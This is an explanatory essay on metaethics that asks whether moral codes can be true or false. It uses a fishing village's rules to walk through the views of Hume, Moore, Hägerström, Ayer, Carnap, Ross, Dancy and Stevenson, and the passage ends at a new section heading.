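# Can moral codes be true or false?

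## What it would mean for a moral code to be true or false

A moral code is a set of general moral rules or principles that a person or community could live by, whether or not anyone does. People often treat codes as correct or incorrect, as when they call the code of a slave-owning society mistaken, or say their grandparents' code was right about debts but wrong about women. But a code also looks like a list of instructions, and people don't ask whether instructions are true.

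Deciding which of these appearances to trust is a task for metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could find out. In *Metaethical Theories*, Dimmock and Fisher (2017) compare the metaethicist to a football commentator, who neither plays nor sets the rules. A metaethical theory may settle what kind of mistake, if any, someone makes in thinking that debts do not matter, but it will not settle whether to pay a particular debt.

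### One rule, three readings

Imagine a fishing village that lives by three rules: return what you borrow; do not strike a guest; share the catch in a bad season. The villagers teach these rules to their children, mostly follow them and shun people who break them, so the rules are the village's adopted code. Someone could put the rule about borrowing into words in at least three ways:

- as a command: "Return what you borrow!"
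- as a moral claim: "Failing to return what you borrow is wrong."
- as a report: "Our code requires people to return what they borrow."

Statements that say what a given code requires, forbids or permits are called norm statements, and hardly anyone doubts that they are true or false. A report that a village has a certain rule, for example, is true if the village has that rule and false if it doesn't. A visitor could check the report by watching and asking, and could sincerely assert it while thinking the rule silly.

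In ordinary speech, a report that a rule exists is easy to confuse with the rule itself. "You must return what you borrow" lays down the rule when a parent says it to a child, but may only report it when a villager says it to a visitor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* traces the point to Jeremy Bentham, who held that a law which only declares what the law already is amounts to "a mere notification of the existence of a law", and to G. H. von Wright, who made the distinction precise in 1963. Anyone who misses the distinction can mistakenly infer "this rule is true" from "it is true that the village has this rule". The dispute over whether moral codes can be true or false is about commands and moral claims, not reports of which rules exist.

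A sentence is a meaningful string of words. A proposition is what someone says by uttering a declarative sentence. People can believe or doubt it, and it stays the same when the sentence is translated into another language. Its truth value is whether it is true or false. Something is truth-apt if it is the kind of thing that can be true or false, so "The net is in the boat" is truth-apt even when the net is on the beach and the sentence is false. The descriptive content of a sentence is its claim about how things are, and its prescriptive content is its instruction to do or not to do something.

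One sentence can have both kinds of content. The philosopher John Searle wrote the general form of a speech act as F(p), where p is a proposition and F is the force with which the speaker uses it. "You will return the net", "Return the net!" and "Will you return the net?" share one p, the borrower's returning the net, but differ in F. The command has some descriptive content because it picks out a state of affairs. But when the borrower returns the net, the proposition becomes true, and we would say that he obeyed the command, not that he made it true. Finding descriptive content in a code's rules is therefore not enough to show that the code can be true or false.

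"Failing to return what you borrow is wrong" looks more like something that can be true or false than a command does. It has the same grammar as "Failing to return what you borrow is common", which certainly can be true or false. But the moral claim may be closer to a command than its grammar suggests.

### Meaning and state of mind

Cognitivism is the view that the grammar is a fair guide. Dimmock and Fisher divide it into a semantic part and a psychological part. The semantic part says that moral sentences are truth-apt, meaning that they can be true or false, as a news reporter's sentences can. The psychological part says that a person who makes a moral judgement has a belief. In the village, the semantic part applies to the sentences in which the villagers state their code. The psychological part applies to whether a villager who accepts the code believes something about keeping other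 people's nets or is simply set against it.

Non-cognitivists typically reject both parts. They think a moral sentence works more like a cheer or an order than a news report, and expresses something more like a desire or an intention than a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* notes that some theories deny only one of the two parts, and that most non-cognitivists now hold a weaker form of the view. Many grant that moral sentences express beliefs in a secondary way, or that they can be true in a thin sense that does not involve matching any moral fact.

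### Four questions in one

"Is the village's code true?" combines four questions. Can the code be true or false at all? If so, is it true? Does its truth depend on the community? And does anyone have reason to obey it?

Answering one of these questions leaves most of the others open. A claim can be truth-apt and false, as "The net is in the boat" was. A code can be true in a way that depends on the community. If "wrong" just means "what our village disapproves of", then the claim about borrowing is true here and may be false across the bay. People can also have reasons to obey a code whether or not it is true. A visitor who hopes to borrow a net next week has a reason to return the one he has now, even if there are no moral truths. Philosophers disagree over whether somebody could recognise that a moral code is true and still sensibly ask whether it gave him any reason to obey.

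The main positions in metaethics differ in how they answer.

| Position | Truth-apt? | Is any of it true? | Does its truth depend on the community? | Does anyone have reason to obey? | The borrowing rule in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes, many moral claims are | No | Realists disagree | Keeping the net is wrong whatever the village thinks |
| Error theory | Yes | No | The question lapses | Perhaps, but not a moral reason | The rule ascribes a wrongness that no action has |
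| Relativism | Yes | Yes, relative to a code or framework | Yes, where the framework is the community's | Usually those who accept the code | Wrong by this village's code, perhaps not by the next one's |
| Subjectivism | Yes | Yes, when the relevant people disapprove | Yes, where those people are the community | Usually those who share the attitude | "Wrong" means that the speaker, or the village, disapproves |
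| Non-cognitivism | No, or only in a thin sense | Not in any robust sense | No, since attitudes do not make it true | To say so is to express a further attitude | The speaker opposes keeping the net, and describes no moral fact |

Readers most often confuse subjectivism with non-cognitivism, because both involve attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them with the example of a person who dislikes a play. She can say "I dislike it", which is a true or false statement about herself, or she can boo, which is neither true nor false. Subjectivists think moral claims are like the statement, while non-cognitivists think they are like the boo. Realists and error theorists agree about what moral claims mean but disagree about whether anything in the world makes them true. Dimmock and Fisher's map of the field also includes people who are both realists and non-cognitivists,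 though they report knowing of only one.

### The morality a society has and the standards for judging it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished positive morality from critical morality in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). Positive morality is the morality that a social group actually accepts and shares. Critical morality consists of the general moral principles that people use to criticise social institutions, including positive morality. A villager who says that her village's code is too hard on debtors is using critical morality to judge positive morality. Hart's book asks whether the criminal law should punish immorality "as such", as English judges had recently said it should. His main criticism of Lord Devlin and other defenders of enforcement was that they failed to distinguish the two kinds of morality. A society's conventional views may be arbitrary, or rest on ignorance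 and prejudice, and the fact that most people hold them does not justify imposing them on the rest.

In Hart's terms, the village's adopted code is its positive morality, which norm statements describe, while "The village is wrong to protect guests and not servants" belongs to critical morality. Given this distinction, evidence that the villagers live by a rule is not by itself evidence that the rule is correct, however much of it there is. A relativist who thinks otherwise needs an argument to connect the two. The distinction does not show that critical principles are true, since a non-cognitivist can also draw it and say that the critic is setting her own attitudes against the village's.

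### What truth would demand of a whole code

Suppose now that the cognitivist is right and that the moral claims in the code are truth-apt. What would make the whole code true? The simplest proposal treats each rule as a generalisation about every action whatever:

*For every action x, if x is a failure to return what one borrowed, then x is wrong.*

The rules about guests and the catch become generalisations of the same form. If we call the three generalisations B, G and C, the code is the conjunction "B and G and C", which is true only if all three are true. Each is false if even one action fits its description without being wrong, so a single counterexample to any of them makes the code false.

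For a counterexample, suppose a villager lends out his gutting knife, comes back drunk and furious, and demands it so that he can go after his brother. (Socrates uses much the same case in the first book of Plato's *Republic*.) Keeping the knife is not wrong, so B is false, and so is the code. But the rules about guests and about the catch may still be true, and it does not follow that people may generally keep what they borrow, or that some rival code is true.

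Rules of this kind can also conflict. Suppose a villager owes a basket of dried fish to a neighbour whose store is full. The season turns bad, and the basket is all he has to share with the hungry. He must break either the rule about borrowing, by giving the fish away, or the rule about sharing, by returning it. The two rules contradict each other only if we assume that a person always has some option that is not wrong, but that assumption is hard to give up. Jonathan Dancy argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that if every conflict between such "absolute" principles proves one of them false, then there are never real moral reasons on both sides of a case, only badly drafted principles. He thinks this leaves out a vital part of moral life.

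Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, had already offered a way to keep general principles and allow for conflict. A man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose may break the promise to prevent a serious accident. He does not stop recognising a duty to keep his word. He feels some compunction, and he owes it to the friend to make up for the breach. Ross concluded that the principle about promises concerns what he called a prima facie duty. An act has this status because it is of a certain kind, such as the keeping of a promise, and it would be the agent's actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross's comparison was with forces in physics. Gravitation gives a body a tendency to move in one direction, while the body's actual path depends on all the forces on it. Rewritten in this way, the first rule becomes:

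*For every action x, if x is a failure to return what one borrowed, that counts against x.*

The drunk man's knife is no longer a counterexample, because his owning it counts in favour of handing it over, but the danger to his brother counts for more. The basket of fish is no longer a contradiction either. Ross thought that people should, other things being equal, pay their debts before they give to charity, but that a promise is outweighed when it is comparatively trivial and the good at stake is very great.

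Ross held that principles of this kind are true and "part of the fundamental nature of the universe". He thought they were self-evident to a mature and attentive mind, as mathematical axioms are. He admitted that he had no proof for a reader who did not find it self-evident that a promise creates a claim, and could only ask that reader to reflect again. This offers little help in persuading people who hold a different code. Ross also held that no principle determines how the considerations add up, and that judgements about what to do in a particular case are never more than probable opinion. Two people could therefore both know a true code completely and still disagree about what to do.

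### Dancy's doubt about general principles

Dancy denies even that the considerations always count the same way. He argues that a feature that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against. Selim Berker's seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) describes one of Dancy's examples, which is close to the village case. Having borrowed a book normally gives someone a reason to return it to the lender, but it gives no reason at all if the lender had stolen the book from a library. If Dancy is right, someone who borrows a stolen net likewise has no reason to return it to the thief, not even a weak one that the real owner's claim outweighs, so Ross's version of the rule is false as well.

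An obvious repair is to add ownership to the rule, making it "return what you borrow from its rightful owner." Dancy answers, first, that such repairs have no obvious stopping point, since the next critic will bring up an agreement made under threat, and then something else. Second, the lender's owning the net is an enabling condition, something that has to hold for the borrowing to be a reason to return it, and not part of that reason. Berker doubts that many repairs are needed. He observes in the handout that it is difficult to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases, which would leave a rule short enough to teach to a child. If Dancy then replies only that nothing guarantees an end to the repairs, he has shown at most that reasons need not behave uniformly, which leaves open the possibility that they do.

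Dancy first held that there are no substantial, finite, exceptionless moral principles, or at least that nobody should expect any. He later held that moral thought does not depend on a supply of them, which is compatible with there being some. This retreat seems right, because the stolen net refutes the rule as worded but leaves open whether a better-worded rule is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that several of Dancy's critics make a related point. Reasons might vary from case to case in a regular way, and a code could then list the reasons together with the conditions that stop them from counting as reasons.

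Dancy still accepts that there are moral truths, such as that this villager ought to take this net back today. He doubts that such truths ever form a code. In one sense they must. Most philosophers accept that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect, so an enormous list pairing every possible situation with its moral verdict would consist of true generalisations. But both sides in the debate refuse to call the entries on that list principles, because they would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. A moral code must also be something people can live by, and nobody could live by this list.

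Another reply is to question the word "every". "Tigers have stripes" is true even if an occasional tiger has none. Linguists call such sentences generics, and Ravi Thakral has argued that moral principles are generics too. Mark Lance and Margaret Little similarly take "lying is wrong" to hold under normal conditions, which a game of bluff, for instance, does not meet. If "Failing to return what you borrow is wrong" works like this, it can be true despite the drunk man's knife and the stolen net, and the simple test by counterexample was the wrong test for a code. But generics differ greatly in how many exceptions they allow. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes do not. So a defender of the village's code who reads its rules as generics has to explain how many exceptions, and of what kind, would make a rule false.

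## From Hume to Hägerström, 1739–1911: the first arguments that morality is not a matter of truth

In the early eighteenth century the English philosophers Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston treated morality as literally a matter of truth. Clarke argued in his Boyle lectures of 1705 that some actions fit their circumstances and others do not, and that reason grasps these eternal "fitnesses" as it grasps mathematics. For Clarke, a man who refuses to treat others as he wants them to treat him is as unreasonable as one who says that a first number equals a second but the second does not equal the first. Wollaston argued in *The Religion of Nature Delineated* (1722) that people assert things by their actions as well as their words. A villager who keeps a borrowed net and uses it as his own in effect asserts that it is his, and Wollaston held that the act is wrong because this assertion is false.

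David Hume attacked both theories at the start of Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1740, a year after the first two books. The passage is available as Hume Texts Online's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. A footnote there criticises a "late author", plainly Wollaston. If wrongdoing consists in causing false beliefs, Hume says, then an adulterer who shuts the windows does nothing wrong, and neither does a thief who climbs in unnoticed. Wollaston could reply that an act may contradict the truth even when nobody is watching. Hume's charge of circularity is harder to answer. A thief can "declare" the goods to be his own only if property already exists, and property makes no sense without moral rules about who may use what. Even if every wrong act were a kind of lie, Wollaston would still have to explain why lying is wrong.

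Hume argues against Clarke that the relations reason can demonstrate, such as resemblance or proportion, hold between inanimate objects as well as between people. A sapling that grows up beneath its parent oak and finally kills it stands in the same relations to the oak as a murderer to the father he kills, yet nobody blames the sapling. A defender of Clarke would obviously answer that the sapling has no will. Hume says that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. This seems to dismiss the answer too quickly, since the murderer knows that he is killing his father and the sapling knows nothing. But Hume also challenges his opponents to say exactly which relation they mean, and Clarke's term "fitness" hardly specifies one.

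### Hume's argument about truth

The section also contains a more general argument, and later philosophers have made a great deal of it. It runs as follows:

1. Reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood.
2. Truth is agreement, and falsehood disagreement, with the real relations of ideas (as in mathematics) or with matters of fact.
3. Whatever is incapable of such agreement or disagreement cannot be true or false, and cannot be an object of reason.
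4. Passions, acts of will and actions are incapable of it, because they are "original facts and realities, compleat in themselves".
5. So passions, acts of will and actions are neither true nor false, and neither agree with reason nor conflict with it.

The fourth premise is that these things represent nothing. A map can be wrong about the bay because it represents the bay, but anger at a neighbour does not represent anything in that way. The anger may rest on a false belief that he kept the net. Hume answers that the mistake is then in the belief, and that people call the passion unreasonable only in a figurative sense. He imagines a man who wrongly thinks a distant fruit is delicious and chooses the wrong way to reach it. Neither error is a defect in the man's moral character.

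This argument works well against Wollaston, who said that actions could be true or false, but it does not show that moral judgements lack truth values. An earthquake is neither true nor false, but the statement "The earthquake was severe" is one or the other. Similarly, keeping the net could lack a truth value while "Keeping the net was wrong" had one. To extend the argument to moral judgements, Hume would need the further premise that a moral judgement is itself a passion or an act of will.

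Hume comes nearest to supplying one with an argument from motivation. He argues that morals "excite passions, and produce or prevent actions", that reason alone never does, and that the rules of morality are therefore not conclusions of reason. But Hume himself allows that reason can excite a passion by informing us that a proper object of it exists. A belief that keeping the net is wrong might move a villager in this way, provided he already wants to avoid doing wrong. A claim can also have a truth value even if nobody reached it by reasoning. People find out that the sea is cold by feeling it, and it is still true that it is cold.

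Hume says that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find passions, motives, acts of will and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. You find the vice only when you look within yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. He concludes that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that your nature gives you a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this is subjectivism, which makes the judgement a true or false report about the speaker. Non-cognitivists have often claimed Hume as an ancestor, but his conclusion counts against that claim.

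### From "is" to "ought"

Hume ends the section by remarking on how moralists write. They reason for a while about God or human affairs, always saying what is or is not the case, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". Hume argues that they need to explain this "ought", because it expresses "some new relation or affirmation". They also need to give a reason for thinking this relation can be deduced from others "which are entirely different from it", since such a deduction seems inconceivable.

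On the most common reading, Hume's point is that purely factual premises, such as that nets are scarce and the villagers have always returned them, do not logically entail that anyone ought to return a net. Alasdair MacIntyre disputed this reading in *Hume on "Is" and "Ought"* (1959). He pointed out that "deduction" could mean any kind of inference in Hume's day, and that Hume went on to explain the rules of justice by human needs and interests. MacIntyre thought Hume was asking how to get from "is" to "ought", not claiming that nobody could. Others take the passage as a final argument against Clarke and his allies. Non-cognitivists go further and take it as a sign that "ought" sentences do not state facts at all.

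The anti-Clarke reading best fits the passage's closing words, where Hume says that attention to the point would show that reason does not perceive the distinction between vice and virtue. The non-cognitivist reading fits badly with his calling an "ought" an affirmation, since affirmations can be true. Even if the logical reading is right, it shows little about whether moral claims can be true. Charles Pigden, in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989), observed that no interesting conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that do not mention hedgehogs, but nobody infers from this that there are no facts about hedgehogs.

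### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore also separated moral words sharply from the rest of the language, but he did so in defence of moral truth. He argues in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that if "good" simply meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, and nobody who understood the words could wonder about that. But people do wonder whether pleasure is always good. Moore thought that the question would stay open for any other natural property, and that definitions in terms of a supernatural reality failed too. The same test seems to defeat the definition of "wrong" as "what our village disapproves of", since a villager can grant that the village disapproves of lending nets to strangers and still ask whether lending them is wrong.

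Moore thought "good" must name something complex and definable, name something simple, or mean nothing at all. The open question argument was supposed to rule out the first possibility, and he rejected the third because people who ask whether pleasure is good clearly have something in mind. He concluded that goodness is a real property, as simple and indefinable as yellow but not part of the natural world. On this view, claims that something is good in itself are true or false, though like Ross's principles they cannot be proved.

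Later non-cognitivists, including A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson in the 1930s, agreed with Moore that "good" names no natural property, but added that it names no other kind of property either. They had noticed that a word can name nothing and still have a use, a possibility Moore had not listed. On their view, "good" is used to express an attitude, so they did not have to believe, as Moore did, in a property that no observation detects. Their view also explains why Moore's question stays open, since someone can accept every description of an action and still neither approve nor disapprove of it.

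Both sides, however, may have inferred too much from the test. Before modern chemistry, a person who knew what "water" meant could wonder whether water was H₂O, even though it is. An open question may show that two expressions differ in meaning, but not that they pick out different properties. If so, Moore has not shown that goodness is non-natural, and his opponents cannot use his argument to show that "good" names nothing.

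### Hägerström's lecture of 1911

In his inaugural lecture as professor of practical philosophy at Uppsala in March 1911, the Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström denied outright that there is moral truth. He published the lecture the next month as *Om moraliska föreställningars sanning* (1911), or "On the Truth of Moral Ideas". Thomas Mautner, in Hans Larsson Samfundet's *Insikt och Handling* (2000), reports that Hägerström still expected philosophical ethics to establish the highest practical value as late as the autumn of 1906, and dates his change of mind to early 1907.

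The lecture begins with the diversity of moral codes. Hägerström retold Herodotus's story of the Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, and an Indian people who ate theirs, each horrified by the other's custom. He asked what standard could show which of them was right. People who appeal to evolution and say that later codes are better don't answer this question, because they already need a standard for judging codes to call a change an improvement.

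The Lund philosopher Hans Larsson replied in 1915 that both peoples were acting out of piety towards their fathers, so they may have shared a principle and differed only in how they applied it. Petersson (2003), in *Hans Larsson och värdenihilismen*, says Larsson was right that the example proves no deep disagreement. But agreement would not have given Hägerström his standard either, since people who all judge alike can still ask whether they judge correctly. Petersson adds that the theory does not predict disagreement, because people might happen to share feelings. The diversity described in the lecture therefore raises the question of moral truth but does not settle it.

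Hägerström then suggested that it might be confused to ask whether a moral idea is true. Gold is neither just nor unjust, and perhaps "ought" likewise neither holds nor fails to hold of an action. If a moral idea in itself represents nothing as being so, the question is absurd.

Hägerström starts from Kant's remark that duty presents itself to us only when we are acting or about to act. He infers that a duty must be able to move us, and so must engage our interest. *Hägerströms huvudargument* (Danielsson 1990) reprints the rest of the argument in full. If we only observe ourselves, with detachment, we may find a feeling of duty and an interest in doing something, but these are mental events, and we do not find among them that the action *ought* to happen. If we observe the action, we may find that we desire it intensely, that it will make everyone happy, or even that a god commands it, but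 we never find that it is worth doing. For an indifferent observer, it is meaningless to say that one thing is better than another. "Ought" has a definite meaning again only once we are about to act and have competing motives.

He then adds that when we take something to be true, we take it to be so whatever we feel about it. But "ought" means nothing apart from feeling and interest, so he concludes that in a moral idea we do not take the "ought" to belong to the action.

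This is close to Hume's treatment of murder, but it goes a step further. Hume identified the matter of fact as the disapproval he felt. Hägerström argues that this feeling is just another fact and, like the others, contains no "ought". A villager who says "I disapprove of keeping the net" may be accurately reporting his state of mind without condemning anyone.

It is less clear how the argument is meant to work. In Petersson's reconstruction, Hägerström argues that valuations are not judgements because a valuation cannot exist without a certain feeling, while a judgement can exist without any. Danielsson finds little support in the lecture for the second premise, and objects that valuations could be judgements that, by psychological necessity, always come with certain feelings. He thinks the argument is about imagination. On this reading, an indifferent person can imagine the desire, the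 happiness and the divine command, but not that the action is a duty, whereas we can imagine the content of a genuine judgement whatever our attitude. Danielsson admits that this last claim is the easier one to reject, and it does look weak. A person blind from birth cannot picture red, but "The net is red" is still true or false. Similarly, there could be duties even if only people who care about something can grasp what a duty is.

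If moral sentences are neither true nor false, we need to explain why almost everyone treats them as though they were. According to Wedberg (1967), in *Hägerström, Axel (1868–1939)*, Hägerström held that "To lie is bad" expresses an association between the idea of lying and an emotion. Parents, teachers and public opinion keep such associations stable, and people mistake this stability for truth. A child in the village who has heard the rule about nets from every adult she knows will feel that it states a fact.

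Hägerström closed by saying that moral science can be a teaching about morality but not a teaching in morals. A philosopher can investigate how the village came to have its rule about borrowing, what feelings support it and what follows from it, but has no special authority to declare it right or wrong. Mautner points out that this conclusion needs two more premises, that science must be free of values and that moral philosophy must be a science. Someone who rejected the second could accept everything Hägerström says about truth and still teach morals. Hägerström himself hardly stopped teaching morals. In the lecture he spoke for those who wish above all for the happiness and cultivation of humanity, and he predicted that morality would be reborn, milder and more far-sighted, once people gave up believing in objective values. He could reply that he was expressing his feelings as a man, not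 teaching as a philosopher.

### The revision of 1912

One of Danielsson's objections, especially awkward for the lecture, is that people who call something good often mean that it would be good whatever they thought of it. If a villager says that keeping the net would be wrong even if nobody minded, and means it, he is representing something as true.

Hägerström made room for such claims the following year by distinguishing primary from secondary valuations. A primary valuation is the emotional response itself, such as a fisherman's indignation on seeing his neighbour keep the net, and Hägerström still applied his 1911 theory to it. A secondary valuation is a claim that the act has a special value property, one with which the indignation seems to acquaint us. Hägerström held that such a claim is always false, because there is no such property and what we take for one is a feeling projected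 onto the object. This anticipated the error theory that J. L. Mackie developed independently decades later. If the three rules of the village's code are read as claims that certain acts have the property of being wrong, they are false on this view, rather than neither true nor false as on the 1911 theory.

Petersson notes that the two theories existed side by side in Hägerström's work, and that he wavered over whether valuations can stand in logical relations to one another. False judgements can stand in such relations, since one may contradict or follow from another, but it is harder to see how bare feelings could. In 1917 he denied that practical inference exists, arguing that it would require judgements.

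Wedberg explains that in some works Hägerström held that when a painting pleases me, I project my pleasure onto it and so perceive it as pleasant, just as I perceive it as square or dark. But then it is hard to say why the painting really is dark but is not really pleasant. Hume had compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, but he did not face this problem, because he thought that colours too were only perceptions in the mind. Hägerström wanted to treat colours, but not values, as part of the world. He suggested that we experience emotional qualities without locating them anywhere in space, and also that they belong to the body of the person who has the emotion. Wedberg finds both explanations obscure, and two later Swedish critics, Einar Tegen and Sören Halldén, began their attacks on the theory with this difficulty.

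## Moral judgements as feelings and commands, 1930s to 1960s

Hägerström denied moral truth because of what he thought people find when they examine their own valuing. In the 1930s other philosophers reached much the same conclusion from a theory of meaning developed by the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians that formed around Moritz Schlick in the early 1920s. As A. J. Ayer recalled in his introduction to the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959), the Circle recognised only two kinds of proposition as meaningful. Formal propositions, such as those of logic and mathematics, are true because of what their symbols mean, while factual propositions must be testable by observation.

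### The verification criterion

The verification criterion of meaning is the demand that factual statements be testable. Ayer gave the best-known English version in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He required only that some possible observation be relevant to whether the sentence is true. He did not require conclusive proof, since no finite number of observations proves that arsenic is poisonous. "There are mountains on the far side of the moon" met his requirement because everybody knew what it would be like to find mountains there, even though nobody in 1936 could look. A remark about "the Absolute" entering into evolution and progress, which Ayer took from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, failed because no observation could support or undermine it.

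The report "Our villagers shun people who keep borrowed nets" passes easily. "Keeping a borrowed net is wrong" is harder. A visitor can observe the owner's hunger, the quarrel and the shunning, but someone who thinks there is nothing wrong with keeping the net expects to observe exactly the same things. The positivists' argument about this sentence runs as follows:

1. A sentence is true or false only if it is true or false by virtue of its meaning, or some possible observation bears on it.
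2. "Keeping a borrowed net is wrong" is not true or false by virtue of its meaning, since people can deny it or assert it without contradicting themselves.
3. It does not state anything on which observation bears, such as that the villagers disapprove or that the owner will suffer.
4. So it is neither true nor false.

If a moral sentence is not a statement, it must have some other use. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, suggested in *Philosophy and Logical Syntax* (1935) that it is used to give a command. According to EBSCO's summary of the book, he thought that "Killing is wrong" has the grammar of an assertion but is a disguised form of "Do not kill", and that commands are neither true nor false. On this reading, a villager who calls the code across the bay mistaken is telling the people there to stop living by it. But he may also think that his great-grandparents' code was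 mistaken, and he cannot give orders to the dead. Carnap would have to say that the villager is ordering the living not to follow their example.

Carnap later compared value statements to wishes, which avoids this difficulty because people can wish that the past had been different. Damböck, in *Carnap's Noncognitivism*, quotes Carnap's mature view that two people could share all their beliefs, reason faultlessly and still wish for different things. Carnap accepted that humanity might one day share a system of values, but he thought this would be an empirical fact about people and would not make the values true.

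### Expressing a feeling and reporting one

Ayer argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole the money. The word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. It shows how the speaker feels about the theft but adds nothing to what he states. The general claim "Stealing money is wrong" therefore states nothing, and Ayer compared it to writing "Stealing money!!" with especially thick exclamation marks. He thought moral words also serve to arouse feelings and prompt action. "It is your duty to tell the truth" has the force of a command, while "It is good to tell the truth" is hardly more than a suggestion.

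Ayer's theory differs from subjectivism, though the two can sound alike, because he holds that a moral judgement shows a feeling without reporting it, as someone's tone of voice can show boredom while they talk about the weather. Suppose someone says "Tolerance is a virtue" and another person replies "You don't approve of it". The reply contradicts the first statement if subjectivism is right, but not on Ayer's theory, under which the first speaker said nothing about his feelings.

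Ayer argued against subjectivists that "wrong" cannot mean "generally disapproved of", because a person can say without contradiction that some generally approved actions are wrong. Nor can it mean "disapproved of by me", because a person can confess without contradiction to sometimes approving of what is wrong. Ayer used the same test against utilitarians who define right actions as those that produce the most happiness.

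This test is another form of Moore's open question and has the same limit, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. So it supports the third premise only if a moral sentence cannot state an observable fact without being synonymous with a description of that fact.

Ayer thought that some sentences containing moral words are true or false. Someone who says "Keeping nets is wrong" may only be describing the norms of a particular society. In an essay for the 1946 edition, he added that a religious person may call an action wrong and mean only that some church authority forbids it, which anyone can check. His theory applies only to purely normative uses of moral words.

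Moore had objected that if moral judgements were reports of feelings, people could never argue about values. If one man says that thrift is a virtue and another says that it is a vice, each may be reporting his own feelings correctly. Ayer admitted that his own theory had the same consequence and accepted it. He said that people who seem to argue about values are really arguing about facts, such as someone's motives or the likely effects of an action. They hope that once they agree on the facts they will feel the same way, and if they have had a similar upbringing they usually do. When this fails, Ayer wrote, "we finally resort to mere abuse". In 1946 he conceded that people can disagree about values without contradicting each other, as they do in matters of taste.

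For Ayer, a villager who calls another community's code mistaken could mean that it rests on false beliefs, or that some of its verdicts do not follow from its own principles. Either claim could be true, the first as a matter of fact and the second as a matter of logic. If he means that the principles themselves are mistaken, he is only voicing his disapproval of them. Ayer held that there is "no sense in asking whether any such system is true", and this applies to the villager's own code too.

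### Emotivism without the criterion

The criterion soon faced the objection that it seems to fail its own test, since it is neither an observable fact nor obviously true by virtue of its meaning. Ayer replied in 1946 that it was a definition of one important sense of "meaning", and admitted that a metaphysician was unlikely to accept it.

The criterion also had a technical fault. In its exact form, a sentence counted as factual if, together with other premises, it entailed an observation that those premises did not entail alone. For example, "Keeping the net is wrong" and the premise "If keeping the net is wrong, then the net is wet" together entail that the net is wet, which anyone can check. The premise alone does not entail this, so the moral sentence passes, and any other sentence would pass in the same way. Ayer admitted the fault and restricted the added premises, but in 1949 the logician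 Alonzo Church showed that practically any sentence or its negation would still pass the revised version.

Ayer held that the emotive theory could survive without the criterion, because it does not entail the rest of his book and is "valid on its own account". He was right that the two are separable, since someone can think that "wrong" expresses a feeling whatever their view of statements in general. But Ayer had used the criterion to dismiss the view of Moore and Ross that moral claims are true and known by intuition. Without it, he could object only that intuitions conflict and that no test decides between them. This might show that nobody can tell which moral claims are true, but some of them might still be true.

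To replace the lost argument, emotivists had to show that their theory explains moral talk better than its rivals do. Brand Blanshard, a critic of the theory, wrote in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* that few moralists would still accept it in its pure form, partly because it flagrantly contradicts the ordinary view that people make moral judgements. Ayer came to accept that calling moral utterances statements is perfectly good English, though he still thought they describe nothing.

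### Stevenson on meaning and disagreement

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson offered an explanation of moral talk that does not depend on the criterion. He developed it in essays from 1937 onwards, which he collected in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson 1963). He began with three conditions that an account of "good" should meet. People must be able to disagree about whether something is good. Goodness must have a "magnetism", so that anyone who recognises it is thereby more inclined to act in its favour. Scientific method alone must not be enough to establish that something is good.

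If "good" meant "desired by my community", people from different communities could not disagree about what is good, since each would be talking about their own community. If it meant "approved by most people", someone could recognise that a thing was good without being drawn to it, and a vote could settle moral questions. Stevenson concluded that people use moral judgements mainly to change attitudes and only secondarily to describe them, a difference he compared to that between irrigating a desert and describing one.

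He therefore distinguished two kinds of meaning. The descriptive meaning of a word is its tendency to call up beliefs and other thoughts. Its emotive meaning is its tendency to express and arouse feelings and attitudes, which it acquires because people have so often used it in emotional situations. In *Ethics and Language* (1944) Stevenson proposed two patterns for analysing moral sentences:

- In the first pattern, "This is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well", and "This is wrong" means "I disapprove of this; do so as well".
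- In the second pattern, "This is good" means that the thing has certain qualities, which vary with the speaker and the occasion, and the word "good" adds praise.

He offered the first pattern only as a rough model, because a plain command can provoke resistance, whereas a moral word works by suggestion. In both patterns, part of a moral judgement can be true or false, but in the first its truth is of little interest. The descriptive part of "Keeping the net is wrong" is true if the speaker really disapproves, and a neighbour's "No, it isn't" may be just as true of the neighbour. The speaker and the neighbour conflict in what they ask of a listener, who cannot both join in the disapproval and refuse to.

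Stevenson called a conflict of this sort a disagreement in attitude. The two people have attitudes that cannot both be satisfied, and each wants to change the other's. In a disagreement in belief, by contrast, they hold beliefs that cannot both be true, and each wants to challenge the other's. In one of his examples, two men plan to dine together, and one wants to go to a restaurant that the other dislikes. They can disagree in attitude about where to eat even if they agree in their beliefs about the menu.

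Most moral disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but Stevenson thought that the disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the dispute ends. He imagined a union and a company arguing over whether a pay rise is right. They may disagree about the cost of living, which matters because beliefs about it could change someone's mind about the rise. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even though it is true, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. If the company comes to support the rise, the argument ends, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

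### Two villages with different codes

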